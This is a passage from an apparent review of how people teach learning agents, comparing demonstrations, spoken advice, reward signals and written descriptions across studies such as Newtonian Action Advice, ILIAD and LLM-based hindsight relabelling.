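The behaviour of the teachers who just played for points seems to contradict *Showing versus Doing*, in which people who wanted to teach took detours over the safe colours. Ho and colleagues also found that people behaved differently when teaching in a simpler task, where 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goal squares. The researchers told everyone which goal was correct, and asked one group to reach it and the other to show a partner where it was.

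Reaching a goal already shows which one it is, but people who were teaching still tried to make their goal clear on the way. Suppose the goal is above and to the right of the start, and another possible goal is in the bottom right corner. Moving right first could lead to either one, whereas moving up first makes the bottom corner less likely. For two of the goals, people who were teaching took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 times for people who were only playing. When the goal was in the bottom right corner, people who were teaching also swerved more than those who were playing, which the researchers' model hadn't predicted.

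Teachers may have done less of this in the collecting game because any detour used up part of the 8 seconds. In the game with coloured tiles, teachers lost no points by walking over safe tiles, and the teaching group won about as many points as the group that only played. Concern about their own score is a less likely reason, because most teachers in the 2020 version still played for the highest score even though they knew that the points from their demonstrations didn't count. The researchers looked through the other demonstrations for deliberate teaching strategies, such as collecting a single object to show its value, and found no clear sign of any.

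The changes do help human learners. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants watched the 464 recorded routes from the game with coloured tiles and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the person in the recording was teaching as when they were only playing. Telling observers that the person was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of 1.14, and the increase did not differ significantly according to whether this was true.

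Learners therefore benefited more from a clear route than from knowing that it was a lesson. This fits Milli and Dragan's proof that mistaking a teacher for an ordinary player does no more harm than the opposite mistake. It also means researchers who collect demonstrations for an agent may get better data by asking people to show how a task works than by asking them to do it. The safe colours in this game also applied to new grids, but Ho and colleagues point out that if a learner only has to repeat one route on one grid, the best way to teach the route is to take it.

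### Written advice for ten video games

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) used ten small video games with more to learn than the collecting game, whose rules fit into a sentence or two. Everything on the screen is a coloured square, so players can't guess what an object does from its appearance. In one game, the player wins by touching all the gold squares, but green squares are deadly to anyone who hasn't collected a white one first.

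The 120 participants each played five of the games, with 15 lives to complete four levels of each. Forty had no help. Another 40 read a message from someone in the first group who had played the same game, and could reread it during play. The remaining 40 read messages written by a computer program. People who wrote messages earned a bonus that depended partly on how well their readers did.

With advice from another person, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 to 2.25. In four of the games, players whose message warned them of a danger died 37 to 67 per cent less often. In a game where players have to combine objects to make new ones, those who had read about this discovered the key combinations 43 to 83 per cent faster. These ranges cover both people and the researchers' learning program. People who mention a danger may also write better messages in general, so the warnings may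 not account for the whole difference.

About 11 per cent of the messages contained mistakes. One message had the instruction to push the blue squares into the orange ones, when they had to touch the yellow ones. In another game, a message wrongly listed green squares as dangerous. The person who read it avoided green squares completely in the first three attempts, while other players touched them five times on average. This is only one player, but it shows why a false warning can last, because someone who never touches a green square never finds out that it is safe.

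The study compares advice plus play with play alone. The fall from 4 attempts to 2.25 therefore shows the benefit of advice, but nobody watched a recording of an earlier player, so the study can't show whether words help more than moves. The games come from an earlier experiment by Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. They left the same question open, noting that language might not be necessary for the improvement they saw and suggesting replays and demonstrations as possible extensions.

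That experiment had ten chains of eight people. Each person had two lives per game, then edited the message they had received and passed it on. The first players in the chains won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more than the one before. In most games, a chain got as far as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives in total. Each new player started from the first level with only a few sentences from the previous player, so the messages preserved most of the important knowledge.

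Tessler and colleagues then used the language model GPT-3 to sort nearly 4,000 sentences by content. Its labels matched human ones about 79 per cent of the time. Facts about what particular objects do and specific tips on how to act best predicted the next player's progress, and did so about equally well. General strategies such as "avoid trapping yourself" had a smaller effect. The length of a message made no difference once its content was taken into account.

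In the mushroom game, descriptions worked better than instructions when the learner would later visit new patches. Here, specific tips did about as well as descriptions, probably because the next player faced the same levels.

### A program that learns from play and advice

Colas and colleagues also built a program that combines advice with its own experience. It uses Bayes' rule in the same way as a learner that infers rewards, but its hypotheses are complete sets of game rules:

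P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) P(L | T) P(T)

T is one possible set of rules, E is what has happened in the game so far, and L is the message. The starting probability, P(T), is higher for sets with fewer rules.

A set of rules is a playable game, so the program estimates P(E | T) by repeating its own moves in that game 20 times and counting how often the events it observed occur. For P(L | T), it gives a language model a description of the rules and calculates how likely the model would be to write the exact message received. A message such as "avoid yellow at all cost!" is more likely to come from someone who thinks yellow kills.

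Suppose the program starts out giving a probability of 0.1 to the rule that yellow squares kill. If the message is 50 times as likely to come from a player who knows this rule as from one who doesn't, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 50) / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.85

so the program avoids yellow before it has ever touched it. If it later bumps into a yellow square and survives, the rule no longer fits what it has observed, and the probability drops sharply.

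A game with only five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules. The program therefore keeps 20 candidate sets and repeatedly changes one rule in each. It always accepts a change that makes the set fit the evidence better, and sometimes accepts one that makes the fit worse. The language model also uses the message to suggest changes. Without these suggestions, the program learned significantly more slowly.

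To decide what to try next, the program weighs progress towards winning against what it could find out. The value of finding out what happens in a collision is one minus the share of candidates that make the most common prediction. If 12 candidates predict that green kills and 8 predict that nothing happens, the value is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. If all 20 make the same prediction, it is zero. A convincing message can therefore remove the disagreement that would have led the program to test it. This may be why the program, just like the human player, left green squares alone for the first three attempts after reading the false warning about them.

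Human advice reduced the program's median number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent didn't complete a single level in ten lives. When the language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, played the games directly, it never completed more than one level of any game, and advice didn't significantly help. The same model was good enough to interpret messages for the program, which suggests that it had more trouble with planning than with understanding the advice. It is much weaker than the models of 2026, so its results are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

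The program had an advantage over most agents because it received the exact position and colour of every object and drew its hypotheses from the same small language that the researchers had used to write the games. It therefore started with the concepts "kills", "pushes" and "transforms", much as a person does.

The program could also write advice by describing its most probable set of rules. People learned about as well from these messages as from human ones. The program learned better from program-written messages than from human ones, partly because people wrote things it couldn't interpret, such as "orange is like terminator".

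### Skills that are hard to put into words

People gained least from advice in games that required fast reactions. These included *aliens*, in which the player shoots moving targets while dodging their fire, and *missileCommand*, in which the player must stop fast-moving squares before they reach the squares that need protecting. The player can learn from advice which squares to stop first, but still needs practice to reach them in time.

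Advice still helped in *avoidGeorge*, another fast game, because the winning strategy isn't obvious. The player has to keep restoring squares that an enemy has changed, which a message can explain in one line. Without help, the median player failed to complete any of the game's four levels.

In all these experiments, the knowledge that mattered was easy to express in a few common words. Sumers and colleagues note that music, dance and sports teachers still rely on demonstration even though their fields have many specialised words. Another example is making stone tools by striking flakes off a core. *Teaching to make stone tools* (Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera, 2017) describes an experiment on this with an expert and groups of beginners. Beginners who could only watch and copy had trouble detaching flakes and didn't choose where to strike as the expert did. Those taught with gestures or speech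 made choices much closer to the expert's. During the lesson, gestures and speech worked about equally well for teaching a particular sequence of strikes. After a single session, no group matched the expert's results.

A music or sports teacher can also talk while demonstrating, telling the learner which part of a movement to watch. Each teacher in the collecting game could either demonstrate or use language, but not both, so the results don't show how much better the teachers would have done with both.

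## Experiments in which people train agents

A person training a program can send only the kinds of signal it accepts, and people don't always use those signals as the designers intended. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It could reach about 10,000 situations, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

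The trainers could only send the robot rewards; they couldn't control it or tell it what to do. They dragged the mouse to set a reward between −1 and 1, which applied to the situation in general or, if they clicked on an object, to that object. The robot learned with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from reward. All but one of the trainers succeeded.

### What people do with a reward button

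Many people used reward messages to suggest the robot's next move, although the instructions described the messages as feedback and a reward in Q-learning refers to something that has already happened. Fifteen of the 18 participants sent rewards for the bowl or tray while it stood empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. The algorithm did not use which object people had clicked on, so a click that meant "take the bowl" strengthened whatever the robot had just done.

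People also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive, and most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before the robot was doing well. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have given up on criticism because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it. This bias towards praise can lead a praise-maximising agent to go in circles.

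The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the task. Trainers reported that they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Many also stopped rewarding particular objects once they noticed that doing so made no difference. People therefore adapt to the learner, but not always in ways that help it, since Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

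Thomaz and colleagues proposed a separate guidance signal, in which right-clicking an object would make the robot choose an action involving that object. A companion paper with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* by Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), reports that adding guidance significantly improved several measures in a second user study. When people were later given a separate button for encouragement, they used the reward signal less for that purpose.

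### Judging and demonstrating

Knox and colleagues ran a pilot study in 2011 to compare feedback with demonstration. Sixteen students in an introductory computer science course taught agents to balance a pole on a cart and to drive a car with a weak engine up a hill. For each task, a student trained one agent with TAMER, by pressing keys for reward and punishment, and another by controlling it. Both agents handled new situations by looking up the most similar recorded ones, and neither received the task's own reward.

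Agents taught by demonstration did better on both tasks than agents taught by feedback. But there was almost no difference when comparing only the method each student used second. Feedback seemed to work better when it came second, perhaps because students had already learned the task by controlling the agent. Knox and colleagues had expected judging to need less skill than demonstrating. After the pilot, they suggested that people play an unfamiliar task themselves, or watch someone play it well, before training an agent by feedback.

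The order of the methods may explain much of the overall difference, because coin tosses put feedback first for 14 of the 16 students in the pole task and 9 of 13 in the car task. The pole task's result for feedback given second therefore comes from only two students. Partway through the study, the researchers began telling students to give feedback more often. Agents trained by feedback then did better on both tasks, but so did agents trained by demonstration, which the advice didn't concern. The researchers ran no significance tests because there were so few students.

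The pilot also points to a practical problem with demonstrations. People recording them see only their own play, so they can't watch the agent use what it has learned so far, as people pressing feedback keys can. In the car task, teachers had no way of knowing that the agents they trained by demonstration consistently did worse on their own than the teachers had done at the controls.

### Letting the demonstrator watch the learner

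In *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration* (2010), Zang, Tian and colleagues tested whether seeing the learner play helps people demonstrate. Twenty people taught an agent a small version of Pac-Man with nine dots and one ghost. Ten of them demonstrated 30 games in a row, after which the agent practised alone for 60 games. The other ten demonstrated 15 games, and the agent practised for 30. They then watched it play another 45 games and could step in up to 15 times by pausing the game, rewinding it to before a mistake and playing on from there.

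These corrections resemble the interventions described earlier because they start from situations the learner reached itself. The group that could watch gave only 24 demonstrations on average, about nine of which covered just part of a game, but their agents still scored higher by the end. The difference in the final game had a p-value of 0.023. This result is encouraging but not firm, because it comes from two groups of ten and a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction.

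The evidence for why watching would help is better. Every teacher who watched could estimate how well the agent played, but only half of the others could. Seven of the ten who watched said they had changed how they taught, and those whose agents had started out worst changed the most. Agents whose teachers changed a lot improved fastest around game 60, when the new demonstrations had begun to accumulate, while the other agents in this group improved fastest around game 21.

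Watching also made teaching more satisfying. All ten teachers who watched felt they had made a difference, compared with five in the other group. Seven of those who only recorded demonstrations grew tired of the task within the session. Half of those who watched said their interest depended on how the agent was doing, and four of them would have continued until it played well. Zang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations from ordinary users are better for getting an agent to a satisfactory level than for perfecting it, because people lose interest once it plays well enough.

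### Advice that lasts for several steps

The people who trained Sophie wanted to suggest the next move, but Sophie couldn't use their suggestions. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, designed an algorithm that lets teachers suggest moves by voice. Its name comes from Newton's first law, by which a moving object keeps moving until a force acts on it. Advice acts like a push on the agent, and "friction" ends its effect after a set number of steps, S.

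If S is 5 and the teacher says "right", the agent moves right at once, whatever it would have chosen otherwise, and continues for five steps. It stores "right" for the square where it received the instruction, and for each square it then passes through that has no stored advice. After that, the agent goes back to choosing actions by its own estimates. If it returns to a square where it stored "right", even in a later game, it moves right again without being told. A new instruction in the same square replaces the old one.

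The designer sets S from how often people should have to speak:

S = Δt × U

where Δt is the time between pieces of advice in seconds and U is the number of steps per second. In a game that runs at two steps per second, a teacher who speaks every three seconds needs an S of 6. Krening suggests starting with a Δt of 2 to 8 seconds.

In squares without advice, the agent uses Bayesian Q-learning, which tracks how uncertain each action value is. Where there is advice, the agent always follows it, so only the teacher, not the agent's experience, can correct a mistaken instruction. Krening accepts this limitation because the aim is to let people teach the agent to do a task the way they want. An agent that follows advice only some of the time may reach a higher reward, but people find it frustrating because it seems to ignore them.

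The test game, Radiation World, shows the difference between the two aims. The agent has to find an injured person who can't move after a radiation leak and bring them to the exit. With S set to 5, the teacher needed only the words "down" and "right" to guide the agent to a 10-step solution worth 102 points, which it used in every game, including the first. Without persistence, the teacher would have had to speak ten times. The 10-step route passes next to the radiation. With four words ("right", "down", "left", "right"), the teacher guided the agent along a safer 12-step route worth 100 points, and the agent kept to this route although the shorter one scored more.

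### Why the scripted teacher misjudged persistence

Krening first tested the algorithm with a simulated teacher that had a correct direction for every square and gave advice at each step with a fixed probability. When advice lasted only one step, the agent did better the more often it received advice. It also learned faster with advice 20 per cent of the time than an agent using Policy Shaping did with critique 98 per cent of the time. Policy Shaping treats critique as evidence about the best action.

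The program derived the critique from the same list of directions, marking a move as good if it matched and bad if it didn't. The two agents still received different amounts of information, because "bad" doesn't show which of the other three directions is right. These tests varied the amount of advice but not its accuracy, so they don't show how an agent that always obeys copes with a careless teacher.

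When the program gave advice 20 per cent of the time, advice that lasted five steps helped at first but later led to worse play than advice that lasted one step. The agent would follow an instruction until it hit a wall, store that instruction for the square beside the wall, and keep walking into the wall whenever it returned to that square. Because the program gave advice at random, it often gave none, and the agent repeated the mistake over many games.

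A person who saw the agent pushing against a wall would speak up immediately. People who want to speak less also keep the most important advice, such as the two words that solve the rescue game, whereas the program dropped advice at random. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, the published version of the work, Krening and Feigh (2019) point out that researchers relying on this simulation alone might have abandoned long-lasting advice. A more realistic program might fix this error, but it would still not get frustrated as people do.

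### What the human teachers thought

Krening and Feigh asked 24 people to train two agents in the rescue game. The participants were aged 18 to 62 and included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. None was an expert in machine learning. One agent used Newtonian Action Advice, and people taught it with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other used Policy Shaping, and people praised or criticised it in any words they liked, such as "Good job" or "You're wasting time". A program trained on film reviews sorted these comments into positive and negative. One group started with the Newtonian Action Advice agent and the other with the Policy Shaping agent. Participants stopped training an agent when it did what they wanted or when they had had enough.

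After training each agent, people rated it from 0 to 10 on five scales. They rated the agent that took directions as less frustrating, more intelligent, clearer in how it used their input, quicker to respond, and better at doing the task as they intended. All five differences were significant, though the last only narrowly (p = 0.035). This agent also took less time to train, finished the game in fewer steps and earned more reward. The number of spoken inputs did not differ significantly between the agents.

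People taught both agents by voice, so the study compares action advice with evaluative feedback. It does not compare speech with demonstration, and people could have given both the advice and the feedback by pressing keys.

The two agents also differed in more than the content of what people told them. One obeyed each direction immediately and kept doing so, while the other treated each comment as evidence and might not visibly react. A program also had to interpret the free comments and could misread them, whereas the directions needed no interpretation. The ratings therefore apply to two complete systems, and an agent that responded to criticism by reversing its last move might have done better.

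Krening and Feigh traced people's frustration to feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, complicated rules for giving instructions, and waiting for the agent to act on what they had said. Nobody mentioned training time or reward, the two measures researchers report most often. Sophie's trainers similarly complained about signals that "did not seem to be working".

### Rewards from free comments

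Unrestricted comments can convey much more than approval. Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2021), first recorded how people use them. In a version of the collecting game described earlier, with objects worth between −10 and 10 points, 104 teachers sent chat messages to human learners over ten rounds.

Judgements such as "Not a good move" appeared in 63 per cent of rounds, and descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34 per cent. Corrections in words, such as "Top left would have been better", appeared in only 6 per cent. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved. An agent that accepts only one of these forms would miss much of what people want to tell it.

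The researchers reduced every comment to a sentiment score ζ, which measures how positive the comment is, and a list f of the features it refers to. For a judgement, f contains the objects the learner has just collected. For a correction, it contains the objects the learner should have collected, and for a description, the kinds of object the teacher names. The entries in f add up to 1 so that all comments count equally.

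The learner then assumes that

ζ = f · w + noise

where w lists the value of each kind of object. This is linear regression: the program looks for the values that best explain why the teacher was pleased or displeased. It starts by assuming that every value is around zero, with a standard deviation of 5, and updates this after each comment using Bayes' rule.

The table works through three comments from the study, using the sentiment scores from the researchers' program. It assumes nine kinds of object, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, and treats each comment as the first the learner receives. The collection in the last row is invented.

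| Comment | ζ | What f contains | New estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | +13 | Blue squares: 1 | Blue squares 12.7 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | Each of the three yellow kinds: 1/3 | Each yellow kind −15.1 |
| "Keep it up excellent", after collecting three pink squares and a yellow triangle | +17 | Pink squares: 3/4; yellow triangles: 1/4 | Pink squares 19.8, yellow triangles 6.6 |

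The estimates can exceed the true range of values, but the learner mainly needs to know which objects are good and which are better. The last row shows how praise can mislead. The teacher was pleased with the collection as a whole, so if yellow triangles are bad, the learner has drawn a false conclusion from accurate praise. A later comment about yellow would correct it.

### Three learners and live teachers

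Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The literal learner works as described above. The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a message without sentiment, such as "pink circles", as a recommendation. It also gradually lowers the value it assigns to any kind of object the teacher doesn't mention, on the assumption that people mention what matters. The third learner is a small neural network that predicts the values directly from the words and the collected objects. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds from the human pairs and swapped the colours and shapes to create more examples.

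They then paired 148 new people with these learners. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds. For comparison, each learner also received the comments that teachers had originally written to human learners:

| Learner | Comments replayed from human pairs | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
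| Human | not applicable | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner did significantly better than the literal one and came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score. Live teaching had no significant effect overall, but learners improved faster over the rounds with a live teacher, who could respond to what each learner had done. This matches Zang and colleagues' finding that people teach better when they can see the agent play.

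The researchers also gave the learners only one kind of comment at a time and tested them on 100 other layouts. The pragmatic learner averaged 58.2 per cent from descriptions, 50.4 from judgements and 31.7 from corrections in words. The literal learner did almost equally well from descriptions (40.6) and judgements (38.7). Much of the benefit of descriptions therefore came from what people left unsaid, which the pragmatic learner could use only because it had assumptions about how people talk.

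These learners made one choice per round and did not have to plan a route. The researchers had listed the words for each colour and shape by hand. The neural network did not have this list, and it often misread negative descriptions because its training data contained few of them. The experiment shows that ordinary comments contain enough information to recover a simple reward. No group taught by demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show whether comments work better than demonstrations.

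### Time and effort across the two channels

None of the studies above had the same people teach an agent once by demonstration and once by sentences about goals or rules. Research since 2025 has done little to fill this gap. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It let people correct a simulated car with a steering wheel while explaining the correction in words. A language model identifies which features the explanation refers to, such as traffic cones, and the program uses them to interpret the steering. People found the combined system easier to understand and more collaborative than the alternatives, and they preferred the way it drove. Those ratings support using both channels, but they don't measure how much of the teacher's time or effort each one takes.

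Most other recent user studies compare ways of moving a robot. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students needed less practice to guide a robot arm by hand than to steer it with a virtual-reality controller or a 3D mouse, but they preferred the remote controls for collecting large amounts of data. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares hand guidance, a joystick and gestures. Neither study includes teaching in words.

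When researchers have compared demonstration with less physical ways of teaching, demonstration has taken much more effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports an average physical demand of 3.8 for people who answered a robot's questions by choosing between options, and 31.7 for people who moved the robot's arm themselves. Each group had 12 people, and the groups came from separate studies. The first group chose options rather than writing sentences, so its lower physical demand came from not having to move the arm.

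*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) is one of the few studies to time people's use of language. It had no demonstrations because its participants were ten adults with paralysis. The researchers asked them how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen. A questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Choosing between pairs of options was far slower. Participants completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

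Giving comments took two minutes longer than filling in the questionnaire, but people rated it as less mentally and physically demanding. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the comments, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one person who had just finished the exhausting comparisons.

Combining words with actions may be easy for teachers. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system by demonstrating an activity while talking about it. Nineteen found teaching easy, and 18 found it easy to correct what the system had learned. Because they talked and demonstrated at the same time, the ratings don't show how much effort each took.

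Short laboratory sessions may also hide differences in effort. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people demonstrated tasks after hearing prompts that varied in specificity. The researchers had expected more guidance to reduce the workload, but people reported a low workload throughout, perhaps because they had no time pressure and no feedback on how well they were teaching.

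## Experiments with simulated teachers

An experiment that compares ways of teaching may need hundreds of thousands of signals for each method, and several repeats to rule out luck. In *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021) used a program as the teacher because they considered human teachers too expensive and their lessons too hard to reproduce. A program that has computed the best route through a maze can output each move, a point further along the route, or a sentence naming the next door. Because the same program produces every type of signal, any difference in what the agent learns comes from the signal rather than the teacher's skill.

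But a script leaves out much of what people do when they teach. It normally demonstrates only the best route, whereas Ho and colleagues found that people change their route to make it clearer for a learner. People also speak up when they see a lesson going wrong. Krening's scripted teacher didn't, so the experiment gave a misleading picture of long-lasting advice. A script can produce a paragraph as easily as a key press, so researchers have to decide how much effort each signal would take a person.

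### Learning from descriptions of its own attempts

Nguyen and colleagues designed ILIAD (Interactive Learning from Activity Description), a protocol for teachers who can't operate the agent. The agent receives a request and tries to carry it out. The teacher then describes what the agent did, in the same kind of language as the requests. The agent gets no reward and no demonstration, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded.

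Suppose the request is "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and the agent ends up in the bedroom. The teacher describes this as "turn right, walk to the bedroom". The agent has failed, but it now has a correct example of how to carry out a different request, from which it can learn what "turn right" and "walk to" mean. If a later description mentions the kitchen, the agent can combine the two lessons.

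Training works like behavioural cloning with an instruction, except that the agent copies its own moves and the teacher's description replaces the original request.

An untrained agent mostly wanders, and descriptions of wandering have little in common with the requests people make. The algorithm ADEL (Activity-Description Explorative Learner) therefore draws its attempts from a mixture:

P(e | s₁, d*) = λ P_explore(e | s₁) + (1 − λ) P_agent(e | s₁, d*)

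Here e is an attempt, s₁ is the starting point and d* is the request. P_agent is the agent's current policy, and P_explore produces sensible attempts without using the request. In a house, for example, P_explore picks a random shortest path between two and six steps long.

In each round, ADEL takes a request, draws an attempt from the mixture, gets a description of it, stores the pair and trains the policy on the stored pairs. The sensible attempts matter most at the start. Later, the agent's own policy steers the attempts towards the places people ask for, so the descriptions become more relevant. The algorithm can reduce λ over time, but Nguyen and colleagues kept it at 0.5 in their main experiments because this gave slightly better final results.

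The agent did best with both parts of the mixture, succeeding 32.0 per cent of the time at finding its way around houses and 88.0 per cent of the time at editing words. With only the sensible attempts, it reached 29.4 and 55.7 per cent, and without them, 0 and 0.2 per cent.

### When descriptions are informative enough

Nguyen and colleagues proved that a version of ADEL converges to the right behaviour in tasks with a single decision. A series of moves can count as one decision if the agent commits to all of them at the start.

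In this version, the agent collects a large batch of described attempts, retrains, and begins a new batch. Let P*(a | s) be how often a perfect agent would take action a in situation s, averaged over all the requests it might receive, and let Pₙ(a | s) be the same quantity for the learning agent in batch n. After t batches,

distance between P* and the average of P₁ … P_t ≤ (1/σ) √(2 ln|A| / t)

where |A| is the number of possible actions, and σ measures how well the descriptions distinguish between them. Formally, σ is the smallest singular value of the table of probabilities P(d | s, a), which lists how likely each description is after each action.

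Suppose there are two actions and two sentences, and the teacher describes each action with its own sentence with probability q and with the other action's sentence otherwise. Then σ = |2q − 1|. A teacher who always uses a different sentence for each action gives σ = 1. At q = 0.75, σ falls to 0.5 and the same guarantee requires four times as many batches. If the teacher describes both actions as "you moved", the agent can't tell them apart, so σ is 0 and the guarantee no longer holds.

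The number of actions matters much less, because only its logarithm affects how many batches are needed. At σ = 1, bringing the distance below 0.1 takes about 390 batches with seven actions. It takes about 7,800, or 20 times as many, when the actions are all 80 quadrillion sequences of 20 key presses.

Once the overall frequencies are right, Bayes' rule gives the action for a particular request:

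P(a | s, d) ∝ P(d | s, a) P(a | s)

An action that is common overall and that people would often describe with the words of the request is probably the one they want.

The proof assumes that the teacher describes an action exactly as people would phrase a request for it, that the network can represent the policies it needs to learn, and that training finds the best policy for each batch. To satisfy the last assumption, Nguyen and colleagues let the batches grow without limit, so the theorem gives the number of batches but not the number of descriptions a teacher would have to write.

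In *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) counted individual descriptions. They scored each attempt by the probability that the teacher would have described it with the original request. In the worst case, the total score that any learner loses over T attempts, compared with always making the best one, grows in proportion to √(KT), where K is the number of possible attempts, so the loss is ten times as large when K is 100 times as large. In their hard case, the teacher has only two sentences to describe all K attempts, so σ is zero and the ADEL theorem doesn't apply.

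To avoid this dependence on K, Misra and colleagues assume that attempts share a limited number of features, that these features determine how the teacher describes them, and that the agent knows the features in advance. Their algorithm, LORIL, estimates each attempt's score, adds a bonus if the attempt differs from earlier ones, and picks the attempt with the highest total. The loss then grows with √T and the number of features, but not with the number of possible attempts. LORIL did better than the alternatives in a test with images and English instructions, even though the assumption about features didn't hold there.

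### Descriptions against demonstrations and rewards

Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In the first, the agent navigates photographic models of real houses, each with about 117 locations. It follows directions, for example to leave the bedroom, turn right and wait beside the sofa in the living room, and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal. In the second, the agent edits words by writing regular expressions, which are short pieces of code for finding and replacing text. Given the instruction "replace all n with c", for example, it should turn "embolden" into "emboldec".

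The simulated teacher for navigation used a network trained on directions that people had written for known routes. When the agent's route was close enough to the correct one, the program returned a set of human-written directions for the correct route. Otherwise, the network generated several descriptions of the agent's route, and the program kept those that a second network could follow to roughly where the agent had ended up. The program therefore needed access to the correct route to choose its descriptions, although the protocol only requires a teacher to describe what happened.

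The teacher for word editing was given only words before and after the change, with no information about regular expressions. A single word could be ambiguous. Changing "embolden" to "emboldec" fits both "replace n with c" and "replace the last letter with c". A second pair, such as "now" and "cow", rules out the latter, so the teacher used five words at a time.

They compared ADEL with DAgger and with REINFORCE, which learned from a reward for success at the end:

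| | DAgger | REINFORCE | ADEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: success on test requests | 32.0% | 20.5% | 31.9% |
| Navigation: teacher responses needed for 30% in validation | 45,000 | never reached | 406,000 |
| Word editing: success on test requests | 93.0% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Word editing: teacher responses needed for 85% in validation | 118,000 | never reached | 573,000 |

ADEL came close to DAgger's success rate but needed five to nine times as many responses. The tie in navigation also slightly overstates ADEL's performance, because DAgger led 35.6 to 32.2 per cent on the validation requests.

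The gap between ADEL and REINFORCE is harder to interpret. REINFORCE never learned to write a valid regular expression, whereas ADEL explored using a collection of valid ones. Without that collection, ADEL did almost as badly, so REINFORCE's score of zero doesn't show that descriptions alone are better than rewards.

Nguyen and colleagues summarised who has to do the learning under each protocol:

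| Protocol | Teacher's signal | Teacher's effort to learn the medium | Agent's effort to learn the medium and the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Demonstration | Highest | Lowest |
| Reinforcement learning | Numerical reward | None | Highest |
| ILIAD | Description | None | Medium |

Only the last column comes from their experiments. The teacher's column is a judgement about people who already speak the language but would have to learn the controls, and it doesn't include the time each signal takes. They point out that this judgement won't fit everyone. A computer science student may find regular expressions easy, while describing a route could be impossible for someone with a speech disorder.

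### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can now write the descriptions. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays Craftax, an open-ended game with a new world each time. After each run, a language model reads a text log and suggests instructions that the agent appears to have been following. The program compares each suggestion with what happened, rewards the agent if the two are similar enough, and keeps new instructions for later practice. It favors those that the agent can carry out only some of the time.

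These agents completed more kinds of instruction than agents trained with the existing methods. The language model sometimes produced an instruction that the agent hadn't fulfilled, particularly after long runs, so Zhang and colleagues added instructions generated by fixed rules.

The same idea works for agents that use websites. An agent looking for a supplier below a certain price may compare seven suppliers and choose one that is slightly too expensive. It has failed the task, but its run is a good example of how to compare suppliers. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) had one language model write a new request to fit each failed run and another check that the run fulfilled it. Together with a filter for runs with serious reasoning errors, this cut the share of wrong labels from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent. On website tasks that weren't in the training data, models trained on both the successes and the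 relabelled failures did 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points better than models trained on the successes alone.

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), the agent has to make a new attempt at the rewritten task. About half of the runs that had failed the original task passed the rewritten one, so a new description doesn't guarantee that the agent can repeat what it did.

Relabelling 3,000 runs cost Ding $2.98 and took about 26 minutes. At that price, the 406,000 descriptions in the navigation experiment would cost about $400, although those routes consist of photographs rather than text. Needing nine times as many descriptions matters much less when a program can write them. People are still needed where the program can't determine what happened, or where the agent has to learn how people themselves phrase requests.

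### Following advice first, then doing without it

An agent that has learned to follow simple advice needs less help with each new task. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) formalised this in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* as a coaching-augmented decision process. It consists of a set of ordinary reinforcement learning tasks plus one or more coaching functions, each of which gives the agent one kind of advice about what to do next. The agent may use this advice while it learns but not in the final test.

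Training begins with a grounding phase. On simple tasks, the agent learns a policy q(a | s, τ, c), where τ is the task and c is the advice, and the coach rewards it for following the advice. Some kinds of advice are hard to learn this way. Once the agent has learned to follow an easy kind, the coach can use it to guide the agent through a task. Meanwhile, the program records what the harder advice would have been. The agent then learns, through cloning, to take the same actions from the harder advice.

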